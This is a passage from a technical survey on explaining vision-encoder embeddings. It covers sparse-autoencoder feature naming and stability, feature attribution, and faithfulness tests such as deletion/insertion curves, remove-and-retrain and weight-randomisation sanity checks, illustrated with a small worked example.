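A name based on the images that activate a feature most strongly may be wrong for the many images that activate it weakly. Pach and colleagues therefore score each feature by how similar its activating images are to one another, measured with DINOv2, and give more weight to pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly. Their printed formula divides by the number of image pairs, which would give a rarely active feature a score near zero. The reported scores of up to 1.00 make sense only if the calculation divides by the total weight instead.

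For CLIP, the best original coordinate scored 0.01. The best autoencoder feature scored at least 0.57, even when the autoencoder had no more features than the embedding has coordinates. In a user study, 71 people saw the images that most strongly activated each of two features and chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. Their choices matched the score in 79.0% of cases, and in 93.5% when the two scores were very different. A high score means that a feature's images look alike to people and to DINOv2, but it doesn't show that any particular name for the feature is correct. For example, images of monarch butterflies on purple flowers look alike whether the feature responds to the butterflies or the flowers.

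Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, test feature names more directly, on CLIP and DINOv2. For each human-annotated attribute, they search for a small group of features, at least one of which is active whenever the attribute is present. They need groups because an autoencoder may, for example, split "dog" into features for different breeds. They then use pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird whose belly changes from solid to striped. If the names are right, the features matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. Changing one attribute at a time can distinguish a feature that responds to butterflies from one that responds to the flowers often pictured with them, which photographs alone can't do.

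Larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but responded less reliably to the changed attribute, so Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. Part of the better match is due to chance, since a larger dictionary has more features that could match an annotation by coincidence. To correct for this, Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. The existing measures they tried didn't reliably distinguish trained autoencoders from untrained ones.

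Some features are easy to misinterpret if you look only at where they are active. Fel and colleagues found features in DINOv2 that they call "Elsewhere" concepts, which respond everywhere in a picture except on the object the classifier uses them to recognise. A heat map of such a feature for rabbits highlights the surroundings, so a viewer might name it "meadow".

### Does another training run find the same features?

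An autoencoder starts from random weights, and different starting weights can produce different dictionaries. This can happen because an autoencoder with two active features can reconstruct the four-region image's embedding, (4, 2), exactly as either 2 of "face" plus 2.83 of "body" or 4 of "face" plus 2 of "grass". The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, but only the second combination indicates that the picture contains grass.

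Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured this on DINOv2. They paired the features of two runs so that the paired directions agreed as closely as possible, then averaged the cosines. A TopK autoencoder with 2,000 features scored 0.54. They interpret scores of this size as roughly half the concepts surviving a new run, but the average would be the same if every feature had a partner with a cosine of 0.54. Their own design, which requires each direction to stay close to a weighted average of real embeddings, scored 0.93 with almost the same reconstruction error.

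In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) argue that most of this gain comes from the setup. All runs of the new design started with the same dictionary, made by clustering the embeddings, so they agreed perfectly before training. When runs on a language model started from random dictionaries instead, the new design converged more slowly than an ordinary TopK autoencoder. After 50 million tokens, the average cosine distance between dictionaries was about 0.35 for the new design and 0.17 for TopK. The clustered starting directions also share a large common component, which raises their cosines. For DINOv2, the average cosine between cluster centres was 0.30 before subtracting the mean and zero afterwards. *Into the Rabbit Hull* uses the same design, so the same doubts apply to the stability of its 32,000 features.

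Two directions can also agree without the features doing the same thing, because the features may be active on different patches. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compares their effects. The experiment removes a feature from every patch in one layer of the encoder and records the change δ in the final output. It then does the same with the matching feature from another run, which gives δ′. The pair passes if

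$$\frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2} \le 0.25$$

A match barely passes if it produces the right change at half the correct size. Each row of the table covers five training runs and 2,560 pairs.

| Encoder and layer (of 12) | Features | Pairs that pass | Features that pass in all four other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
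| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

None of the 3,200 pairs per row passed when the second autoencoder had random directions, so the passes aren't due to chance. Combining several features from the second run helped only slightly, which suggests that split features explain few of the failures. The autoencoders were trained on only 4,000 images, and larger training sets might give more consistent results.

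Li also shows why similar directions aren't enough. At the layer where the removal takes place, the mismatch between the two features equals

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where c is the cosine of their directions, ρ the cosine of their activations across patches, and r the ratio of their overall strengths. For two equally strong features, the mismatch stays below 0.25 only if cρ is at least 0.875. Even identical directions fail if their activations have a cosine of 0.8. This comparison predicted the result of the full test incorrectly for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first set of test images, so a user can screen features without running the rest of the encoder.

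In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) explain that the stable features account for most of the reconstruction. The unstable ones have little effect individually, but the small subspaces they come from recur across runs. In the four-region example, "face" and "body" span the same plane as "face" and "grass", so a claim about the plane would still hold in a new run, though a claim about "grass" might not.

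### From what a feature encodes to what it does

An accurately named feature may not affect the score a user cares about. The logit lens quickly estimates a feature's effect. For CLIP, it passes the feature's direction alone through the last steps of the encoder and computes the cosine similarity between the result and a caption's embedding. The estimate is the same for every image because it ignores how active the feature is and what else the embedding contains.

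Dreyer and colleagues propose multiplying the activation by the gradient of the score y, the cosine between image and caption. If we leave out the normalisation layer, which adds another scaling factor, their formula becomes

$$R_j = a_j\,\frac{\|v_j\|}{\|x\|}\Big(\text{LogitLens}_j - y\,\cos(v_j, x)\Big)$$

where x is the image's embedding and v_j the direction of feature j. The subtracted term accounts for the fact that adding a feature also dilutes the others. Suppose the four-region image consists of 2 of "face" and 2.83 of "body", and the caption's embedding is (1, 3), which gives a cosine of 0.707.

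| Feature | Logit lens | Activation times gradient | Drop in cosine when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "face" | 0.316 | −0.141 | −0.187 |
| "body" | 0.894 | 0.141 | 0.391 |

The logit lens gives "face" a positive value, but removing "face" raises the cosine to 0.894. The gradient gets both signs right, though it underestimates the effects, especially for "body", because it describes only small changes.

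Dreyer and colleagues tested such scores on 50 images from each of 100 ImageNet classes. They ran deletion and insertion tests on features instead of pixels, recording the cosine similarity with the correct class name. Activation times gradient did better than the logit lens on both tests. Multiplying the logit lens by the activation closed most of the gap for deletion but less of it for insertion, where interactions between features matter more. Integrated gradients generally did better once many features had been removed, but took several times as much computation. Activation alone was a poor measure of a feature's importance. In two of the models, the most active features sometimes contributed nothing to the match with the caption or even reduced it.

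Combining these scores with names can reveal features that matter when they shouldn't. For each class, Dreyer and colleagues recorded how much every feature normally contributes, then flagged images from other classes where a feature contributed over three standard deviations more than that. They inspected the flagged features by hand and found more than 220 failures. Some came from ambiguous words, such as "crane" for the bird and the machine, or compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat". Others came from text printed in the picture or objects that often appear together.

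They also examined a skin cancer classifier trained on the embeddings of a medical CLIP model. Two of its most influential features responded to a red or pink background and made the classifier less likely to predict melanoma. The two features contributed only 4.9% and 2.8% of the output on average. Yet when they made the images redder, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. This is stronger evidence than any of the scores above, because they changed the images in the way the features' names imply and observed the predicted effect.

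To repair the classifier, they retrained it with random amounts of the red direction added to the embeddings, which made that direction useless as a clue. Reddening the images then lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 percentage points instead of 20.6. The original fault was in how the classifier used the embedding, and an encoder that records the colour of the skin isn't necessarily faulty. In their ImageNet tests, comparing images with class names was more robust to such misleading correlations than training a classifier on the embeddings, but less robust to ambiguous words and printed text.

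Pach and colleagues instead turned features up. They put an autoencoder between CLIP's image encoder and the language model in LLaVA, a multimodal system. As they raised a "pencil" feature, LLaVA's love poem about a blank white picture gradually became a poem about pencils. In a more systematic test, they set single features to 100 and asked for a one-word description. The average similarity between the answer and the feature's strongest images rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, unrelated pairs of images and class names score 0.185, and correct pairs score 0.283. These experiments show what a feature can make the language model say when it is forced to a high value, but not how much it contributes to answers about ordinary pictures.

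### How much of the vector stays unexplained

A list of features describes the reconstructed vector, which never quite matches the original embedding. To show how close the match is, researchers usually report the share of the embeddings' variance that the reconstruction explains.

| Study | Encoder | Features active at once | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pach and colleagues | CLIP | 1 | 31.3% |
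| Pach and colleagues | CLIP | 20 | 66.8% |
| Pach and colleagues | CLIP | 50 | 74.9% |
| *Into the Rabbit Hull* | DINOv2 | 8 | over 88% |
| Li | SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 | 90.4% |
| Li | DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 | 89.5% |
| Li | DINOv2, layer 11 | 76 | 95.5% |

The figures aren't directly comparable because some are for whole images and others are for single patches. Within Pach and colleagues' experiments, however, when fewer features are active, each looks more focused on a single concept, but together they leave out more of the vector.

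The share of variance doesn't show whether the missing part matters. Suppose an autoencoder can use only one feature for the four-region image and picks "body". The best reconstruction of (4, 2) is then (3, 3), which misses only 10% of the squared length. But a classifier that subtracts the second coordinate from the first would get 2 from the original and 0 from the reconstruction, so the missing 10% contains everything this classifier uses. In SpLiCE, the reconstructions are poor, but classification using them is almost as accurate as with the originals. Feeding the reconstructed vectors to the actual search engine or classifier shows whether its results stay the same.

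More features may not close the gap if concepts aren't directions. Fel and colleagues found that DINOv2's features are less independent than the theory behind sparse autoencoders assumes. They suggest that each patch vector is instead a sum of several mixtures. One mixture might place the patch near "rabbit" among the animals, and another might place it near "brown" among the colours. A concept would then be a bounded region around a typical example. Moving far enough in the "rabbit" direction would leave that region, and beyond that point a larger activation would no longer mean more of the concept.

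## Testing faithfulness by removing and restoring image regions

If a map correctly shows which regions determine an embedding, hiding its highest-ranked regions should change the embedding more than hiding other regions of the same size. Most faithfulness tests measure this effect. They need no human labels and work with any target score. But their results also depend on whether the test removes or restores regions, what fills the hidden regions, and how the encoder reacts to damaged images in general.

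### Deletion and insertion curves

The two most common tests come from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), which applied them to classifiers. For an embedding, they work like this:

1. Rank the regions of the image by their importance in the map.
2. For deletion, hide the highest-ranked region, run the encoder on the altered image and record the target score, such as the cosine with the original embedding.
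3. Hide the next region as well, and continue until nothing is visible.
4. Plot the scores against the share of the image hidden and compute the area under the curve. A smaller area is better, because it means the score fell sooner.
5. For insertion, start with an empty image and restore the regions in the same order. Here a larger area is better.

When the test removes or restores pixels, each step changes a batch of them. RISE turns deleted pixels black and starts its insertion test from a blurred copy of the image. The curves can also track a similarity instead of a class probability. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) already did this, measuring how similar the detector's output for the altered image was to the detection being explained.

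In the four-region example, averaging over random masks, as RELAX does, ranks the regions face, body, grass, sky. Leaving out one region at a time ranks them face, grass, body, sky. For each ranking, the table gives the cosine with h after each step.

| Test and order | Start | 1 region | 2 regions | 3 regions | 4 regions | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, random-masking order | 1 | 0.800 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | **0.437** |
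| Deletion, leave-one-out order | 1 | 0.800 | 0.949 | 0 | 0 | 0.562 |
| Insertion, random-masking order | 0 | 0.894 | 0.976 | 1 | 1 | 0.843 |
| Insertion, leave-one-out order | 0 | 0.894 | 0.990 | 1 | 1 | **0.846** |

The random-masking order wins at deletion and the leave-one-out order wins at insertion, with the same encoder, image and target score.

### Why the two tests disagree

The orders differ only in whether the body or the grass comes second. After two deletions, the cosine depends on whether the grass or the body remains (plus the sky). The body alone nearly reproduces the embedding and the grass alone doesn't, so deletion favors removing the body second. After two insertions, the face is visible with either the body or the grass. The grass complements the face slightly better, so insertion favors restoring the grass second.

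*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) notes that inserting the k most important pixels is the same as removing all the others. An insertion curve is therefore a deletion curve that removes the least important pixels first, and the two tests mostly use different sets of pixels. Møller and colleagues write that the insertion area equals 1 minus the deletion area if both tests use the same fill. This holds for their formula, in which deletion removes the least important pixels first, but not for the RISE version. In the example, the two areas add up to 1.28 for one order and 1.41 for the other.

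In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) write ten removal scores in a common notation and prove that one map can be the best on all ten. The proof assumes that there is a map whose summed importance values track the effect of removal as well as possible for every choice of regions. The four-region encoder has no such map, because its best deletion order starts with the face and its best insertion order starts with the body.

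*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) describes a related pattern in real maps. Sharp maps tend to do well at deletion because removing a few decisive patches lowers the score quickly, while spread-out maps tend to do well at insertion, where secondary evidence also helps.

Deletion and insertion can disagree widely. *AgroVisNet* (2026) tested two kinds of map for a plant disease classifier on 200 images. The maps' deletion areas were 0.356 and 0.340, worse than 0.225 for a random order, but the maps did better than the random order on insertion. The paper attributes this to the leaf filling most of the frame, which leaves enough diseased texture after a compact region is removed. A random order also scatters holes over the whole leaf, which may confuse the classifier more than one large hole does.

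Many papers subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score. In the example, this gives 0.406 for the random-masking order and 0.284 for the leave-one-out order. The difference between these scores comes mostly from deletion, which favors the random-masking order by 0.125, while insertion favors the leave-one-out order by 0.003. Reporting both areas would show this disagreement.

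### Monotonicity correlation

A different kind of test alters each region separately and checks whether the regions with higher importance have larger effects. The version that researchers have used for embeddings comes from *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Martínez, 2020). In the notation of *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), slightly simplified, it is

$$\rho_S\big(|a_i|,\, e_i\big), \qquad e_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(s(x),\, s(x_{\setminus i})\big)\big]$$

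where a_i is the importance of region i, x_{∖i} is the image with random values in that region, and ℓ measures the change in the score, for example as a squared difference. The expectation averages over the random values. ρ_S is Spearman's correlation, which compares only the two rankings. A value of 1 means that they match perfectly.

Taking the absolute value makes the test suitable for maps with negative values, because changing a region that strongly reduces a similarity should also have a large effect.

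Single pixels have tiny effects, so in practice the test removes or restores them in groups. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) sorts the 150,528 values of an image by importance and divides them into 48 groups of 3,136. The pixels in a group can come from all over the image, so altering them may be very different from altering an object.

If we hide regions instead of giving them random values, the leave-one-out order scores exactly 1 in the example and the random-masking order scores 0.8. But no order can score higher than leave-one-out on this test, because leave-one-out's importance values are the same effects that the test measures.

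The similar name "monotonicity" sometimes refers to another test, which *DocXEval* (2026) describes as adding groups from the least to the most important and checking that the output rises at every step. Here the random-masking order passes, with cosines of 0, 0, 0.447, 0.8 and 1. The leave-one-out order fails because adding the grass after the body lowers the cosine from 0.949 to 0.8.

### Similarity kept per unit of mask

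Deletion and insertion need a ranking, which NEM-U doesn't provide, since it selects a set of pixels. In an appendix, Møller and colleagues therefore score a mask by dividing the cosine between the masked image and the original by the mask's average value:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\cos\big(f(x),\, f(m \odot x)\big)}{|m|}$$

Keeping the whole image gives a score of 1. In the example, keeping only the body gives 0.949/0.25 = 3.8, the best score for any set of whole regions.

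A soft mask can score much higher without selecting anything. Suppose every region gets a mask value of 0.1, which dims the whole image to a tenth of its brightness. The embedding shrinks from (4, 2) to (0.4, 0.2), its cosine similarity with the original stays at 1, and the score is 1/0.1 = 10. Dimming the image to a hundredth gives a score of 100. A real encoder's embedding changes direction as the image darkens, so the gain is smaller, but the score still favors faint masks. Rounding all mask values to 0 or 1 before scoring would prevent this.

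Even with rounding, the score rises very steeply as masks get smaller. The highest score in the appendix is 14.09, for NEM-U's masks for SimCLR on COCO photographs. These masks keep 6% of the image and reach a cosine of only 0.82. The other 94% of the image reaches 0.96 but scores 1.02. Most encoders also give an almost empty image some similarity to the original. If that similarity were 0.3, a mask keeping an arbitrary 1% of the image would score 30. Comparing masks of equal size removes the need to divide by mask size.

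### Scores for tables of pairs

None of these tests can evaluate the pair values of an explanation such as FIxLIP. Baniecki and colleagues propose two that can.

The first, the p-faithfulness correlation, draws random masks in which each patch or word stays visible with probability p. For each mask, it adds up the explanation's values for all visible patches and words, including the values for pairs. It then computes Spearman's correlation between these sums and the actual cosine similarities across the masks. It also works for ordinary maps, which have no pair values.

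At p = 0.5, the random-masking map scores 0.82 in the example. Subtracting the sky's 0.757 from all four values raises the score to 0.88 without changing the ranking of the regions. Without this correction, the sum wrongly grows whenever a piece of sky becomes visible. The leave-one-out map scores 0.86, which is between the two. Which map scores highest can also depend on p. As p approaches 1, leave-one-out scores higher than both versions of the random-masking map, because nearly all the masks that hide anything then hide a single region.

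The second test is the area between the insertion and deletion curves. For each k, it finds the set of k patches and words that the explanation predicts will have the highest similarity and the set it predicts will have the lowest. It then measures the actual similarity of each set and adds up the differences over all k. For a map without pair values, this is the same as subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, apart from a constant factor.

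A pair table fitted to all 16 masks of the example correctly picks the body as the best single region and the face and grass as the best pair, which no ranking can do. The differences add up to 1.68 for the pair table, 1.62 for the random-masking order and 1.14 for the leave-one-out order. With hundreds of tokens, checking every set is impossible, so FIxLIP searches greedily and may miss the best sets.

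### Masked images are unlike photographs

The main objection to all these tests is that they give the encoder images unlike those it was trained on. When the score falls, the cause may be the missing content or the strange appearance of the altered image.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. This reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify the photographs, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

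The objection applies more to insertion than to deletion. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) measured how far each altered image was from the training images in the network's own feature space. On average, 80% of the area under the insertion curve came from clearly off-distribution images, while most of the area under the deletion curve came from images close to the training data. They conclude that insertion mainly measures how a network handles strange inputs.

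For embeddings, deletion probably loses some of this advantage. A classifier's probability often falls close to zero after a few removals, so later steps add little to the area under the curve. Cosine similarity falls more slowly. In Møller and colleagues' measurements, it still averaged about 0.7 to 0.8 with half the pixels removed, so heavily damaged images contribute much more to the area.

### Other ways to hide a region

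One possible remedy is a better fill. Picard and colleagues tried 11 fills, including black, the mean colour, noise and shuffled pixels, on a ResNet-50 with more than 15 explanation methods. The methods' ranking on the deletion test changed considerably with the fill. Their ranking on the insertion test was more stable, but Picard and colleagues attribute this to every insertion test starting from off-distribution images.

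They also prove that the problem exists even for a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one feature has the value 3 and weight 1, and another has the value 1 and weight 2. Setting each to zero lowers the output by 3 and 2 respectively, so the first feature matters more under this test. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to each changes the output by 0.5 and 1 on average, so the second matters more under that test. Gradient-times-input is optimal for the first test, and the plain gradient is optimal for the second. Filling with zero therefore favors methods that also measure importance relative to zero.

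The fills that removed information most effectively also produced the strangest images. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion to paint over the removed regions. Generative models may avoid this problem, but they can also restore the information that the test removed. Picard and colleagues describe this with a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow around them. A faithful map ranks the snow first, so the test removes it, and the generative model paints it back in based on the rest of the picture. The classifier's output hardly changes, so the test marks a correct map as wrong. The same would happen with an encoder whose embedding of a dog depends partly on the lawn around it.

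Picard and colleagues address this by computing a fill image for each network that makes all the activations in its next-to-last layer nearly zero. They report that it removes information well while staying closer to the training data than other fills. For a ResNet-50, however, those activations are the embedding, and a vector of zeros has no direction. Once the fill covers the image, the cosine depends on whatever small values remain, so the fill is better suited to tests that use the dot product.

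Another option is to hide less of the input, as FIxLIP does when p is above 0.5. Baniecki and colleagues tried p = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Explanations fitted at 0.7 were more faithful while less than half of the input was missing, and those fitted at 0.3 were more faithful after that. Hiding less also misses repeated content, such as several patches of the same lawn.

Vision transformers allow cleaner removal, because leaving a patch's token out of the sequence requires no fill colour. Picard and colleagues cite Jain and colleagues for the claim that the problem is somewhat better posed for these networks. A sequence with most of its tokens missing is still unusual, however, unless the encoder's training included such sequences. The method can remove only whole patches. It also doesn't apply to convolutional networks, so it can't provide a common test for both designs.

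Researchers haven't settled on a standard for these tests. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* fills missing regions with the mean colour for both deletion and insertion. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes the least relevant pixels first, so a higher deletion score is better, whereas under the RISE convention a lower one is. It also reports results using ROAD, which fills each missing pixel with an estimate from its neighbours plus some noise. Deletion scores from different papers are therefore rarely comparable.

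### Retraining the network on damaged images

Hooker and colleagues address the objection more directly with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They use the map to rank the pixels in every training and test image, replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the mean colour, and train a new network from scratch on these images. If the new network is much less accurate than one trained after random removal, the pixels ranked highest by the map carry information. Because the new network is trained on damaged images, their unusual appearance no longer causes errors.

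Retraining takes a lot of computation. The study needed roughly 1,350 training runs to cover 18 ways of estimating importance, five levels of removal and three photo collections, with five runs for each combination. Hooker and colleagues also acknowledge that the new network is not the one whose behaviour the map explains. Jain, Salman and colleagues consider this the more serious drawback in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), since findings about the new network may not hold for the original.

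In one example, Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, only four of which contain information about the answer, and removed the other 12 first. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until they began removing the informative features. They take this as evidence that retraining is necessary. But all 16 features in their formula share a noise term, and the best linear model uses the 12 "uninformative" features to cancel it. The original model therefore does depend on those 12 features, as the test without retraining indicates, although ROAR correctly shows that a model retrained on the data can be as accurate without them.

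*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) similarly argues that the new network's accuracy depends on how much information about the class remains in the altered images. A method therefore scores well if it removes class information, whether or not the original network used it.

Removing pixels can also reveal the class. If a map outlines a bird, removing the top pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and the new network can learn to recognise the hole. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains that ROAD's noisy fill is meant to hide the outline. It also describes Eval-X, which trains a single network on images with a random half of the pixels missing. That network can test every map, and because the holes are random, it can't learn to associate their shapes with classes.

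Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, identify another leak, caused by negative importance values. Suppose 30 of 100 cats and 90 of 100 tigers in a collection have visible stripes. Stripes are then evidence for "tiger" and against "cat". A correct map gives them a high value in the tiger pictures, where ROAR removes them, and a negative value in the cat pictures, where they stay. Before the removal, 25% of the striped animals were cats. Afterwards, all of them are, so the new network can use stripes to identify cats with certainty. ROAR then gives the correct map a poor score.

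Their solution is to keep the highest-ranked pixels instead of removing them, and to measure how much accuracy the network retains. The fastest version freezes the network and retrains only its final classification layer, on a tenth of the data and for a tenth of the usual number of passes, so it runs about 100 times faster than full retraining. They support the new tests partly by showing that integrated gradients outperforms simpler gradient methods in the small experiments, as they expected from theory. This argument is somewhat circular, because a test validated by a ranking of methods can't provide independent evidence for that ranking.

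Freezing the network is particularly useful for embeddings. Retraining an encoder such as DINOv2 for every map would take too much compute, and the new encoder's vectors wouldn't be comparable with the old ones. With a frozen encoder, the test uses the same embeddings that the map explains. However, the test needs class labels, and it measures only whether the kept pixels preserve information about those classes.

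### What is different about embeddings

A classifier's curve is easy to interpret because at some point the answer becomes wrong. An embedding has no right answer, so nobody can say at what cosine similarity it stops representing the image. Møller and colleagues warn that distances are complicated to measure in high-dimensional spaces and that deletion and insertion curves may be misleading in them.

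It is hard to know what cosine similarity to expect between images with nothing in common. Two random directions in a space with 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, but the embeddings of unrelated images can have cosines well above that. A fall from 1 to 0.5 might therefore mean that half of the content is gone, or that the masked image is no more similar to the original than an unrelated image would be. Baniecki and colleagues rescale each curve so that the complete input is at 100% and the empty input at 0%. Values can then be negative, which means that a partly masked input has a lower similarity than an empty one. Adding curves for a random order and for unrelated photographs would help readers interpret a given drop.

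The changes can also be tiny, as in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, so the area under the curve could be almost the same for a good map and a bad one. The paper instead plots three curves, one for each order of removing pixels: starting with those that bring the two inputs closer together, starting with those that push them apart, and at random. If the map is right, the distance should rise above the random curve in the first case and fall below it in the second. This checks the signs of the importance values as well as their order.

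*Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) avoids damaged pictures by changing the parts of the embedding that represent particular concepts. It then measures the effect on similarity for six encoders, including DINOv3 and SigLIP. The test pictures are composites of CIFAR-10 photographs, so the concepts in them are known. This test suits concept directions, but it can't show which pixels produced the embedding, and an altered embedding may not correspond to any possible image.

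Because of these difficulties, many studies test embedding maps through a classifier, whose probabilities are easier to interpret. Møller and colleagues explain the last embedding of a ResNet-50, then treat the map as an explanation of the predicted class. They compute each map's monotonicity correlation on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

The shortcut can make a correct map fail the test. Suppose a classifier on top of the four-region encoder detects grass using only the second coordinate. Hiding either the body or the grass lowers its output by 1, and hiding the face or the sky does nothing. A map of the embedding that ranks the regions face, body, grass, sky then gets a monotonicity correlation of 0, even though hiding the face changes the embedding far more than hiding any other region. A classifier with many classes uses more of the embedding, so the mismatch may be smaller, but each prediction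 still depends on the directions that matter for one class.

A classifier's confidence curve also depends on both the quality of the map and the robustness of the encoder. In *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, Kibria and Lafond (2026) use such curves to compare two encoders, one first trained on bird species and the other on captions of the same bird photographs. They then trained both to classify species. When they hid the most important patches first, the caption-trained encoder lost confidence faster, which they take as a sign of more faithful explanations. But it was also slightly less robust when they hid the least important patches first. An encoder that is more sensitive to hidden patches in general would show both effects, even if its maps were no better.

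High scores are also weaker evidence when a method is trained on the test itself, as Ra-NEM is on insertion. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimises maps directly for the insertion curve and then examines the computation inside the network. It notes that a high insertion score shows only that the visible pixels are enough to produce the output for one sequence of altered images. The network may process those images differently from the original photograph, and a test that records only the final score can't detect this.

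## Testing with randomised weights, object outlines and planted answers

Unlike deletion and insertion tests, which alter the image, weight randomisation replaces the encoder's learned weights with random ones. If a map shows what the encoder has learned to use, this should change the map.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed this test for classifiers:

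1. Compute the map of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Continue layer by layer towards the input until the whole network is random.
4. After each step, measure how similar the new map is to the original one, using a rank correlation or SSIM, a measure of structural similarity between pictures.

A method passes if its maps become less similar to the originals when the network's weights are randomised. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. They looked like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

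With integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had been randomised, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. But when the signs were included, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so the image remains visible in their output whatever the gradient is.

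In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Gradient maps changed, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. This test doesn't apply to SimCLR and DINO because they use no labels. For CLIP, one could shuffle the captions.

### Passing with noise, failing for good reason

A method that returns fresh random numbers every time passes the test perfectly. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show why SSIM rewards this. One factor in its formula is

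$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a constant. Unrelated noise has zero covariance, which makes the factor small. The gradients of deep networks resemble noise, and this helps them pass. On three classifiers, guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation did worse than gradients under randomisation. Yet they did much better when Binder and colleagues replaced the top-ranked regions with blurred copies and recorded the network's output.

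A faithful map may also correctly stay partly the same, because randomising from the top leaves the early layers intact. If those layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no later layer can. When Binder and colleagues kept the early part of a VGG-16 network, up to layer 12, and randomised the rest five times, lake, grass and skin remained unimportant.

The outcome of the test also depends on the images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so correct maps of a trained and a random network could both show the digit. When they trained a network to tell whole digits from digits with the bottom half missing, guided backpropagation produced clearly different maps for this network and a random one. According to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*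 (2021), the outcome also depends on how the weights are randomised.

### What a random encoder preserves

An embedding's map can correctly stay the same when weights are randomised. Suppose randomising the last layer of the four-region encoder rotates every vector by the quarter turn from the first section. All cosines stay the same, so the RELAX map does too, and it therefore fails the test.

A random layer is rarely an exact rotation, but random linear projections roughly preserve the distances between points. *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (2026) cites this result as the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. With enough coordinates, the projections roughly preserve cosines too. Randomisation doesn't preserve class scores, because a random last layer changes what each score measures. It also doesn't preserve CLIP's similarity between an image and a caption, because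 randomising only the image encoder breaks its match with the text encoder.

Randomising every layer removes everything the encoder has learned, but the embedding still carries information about the image. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a small network for telling cats from cars. In a two-dimensional plot of the network's features, an image's nearest neighbour had the same label in 78% of cases with trained weights and about 62% with random ones. Guessing would give about 50%. *Seeing Eye to AI?* (2025) compared networks' similarity scores with people's similarity judgements for chart symbols and colours. With random weights, most networks agreed with people about as well as a plain pixel-by-pixel comparison did.

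A random encoder may therefore behave somewhat like a pixel comparison, and a correct map of it could well highlight a large, high-contrast animal. But *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) examined untrained versions of 79 architectures and found that the structure they share differs strongly from what trained models learn. We should therefore usually expect randomising the weights to change the map, but we can't say in advance by how much.

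We can test whether the trained and random encoders respond similarly to masking by running both on the same masked images and correlating the two sets of cosines. If the correlation is high, similar maps are no evidence against a method, but if it is low, a map that stays the same can't be faithful to both encoders. RELAX computes its maps from these cosines alone, so the randomisation test adds little for RELAX. The test is more useful for gradient and relevance methods, whose maps can follow the image's edges whatever the encoder does.

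### Comparing entropy instead of the maps themselves

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, randomise the whole network at once and compare how complex the two maps are:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_b p_b \ln p_b$$

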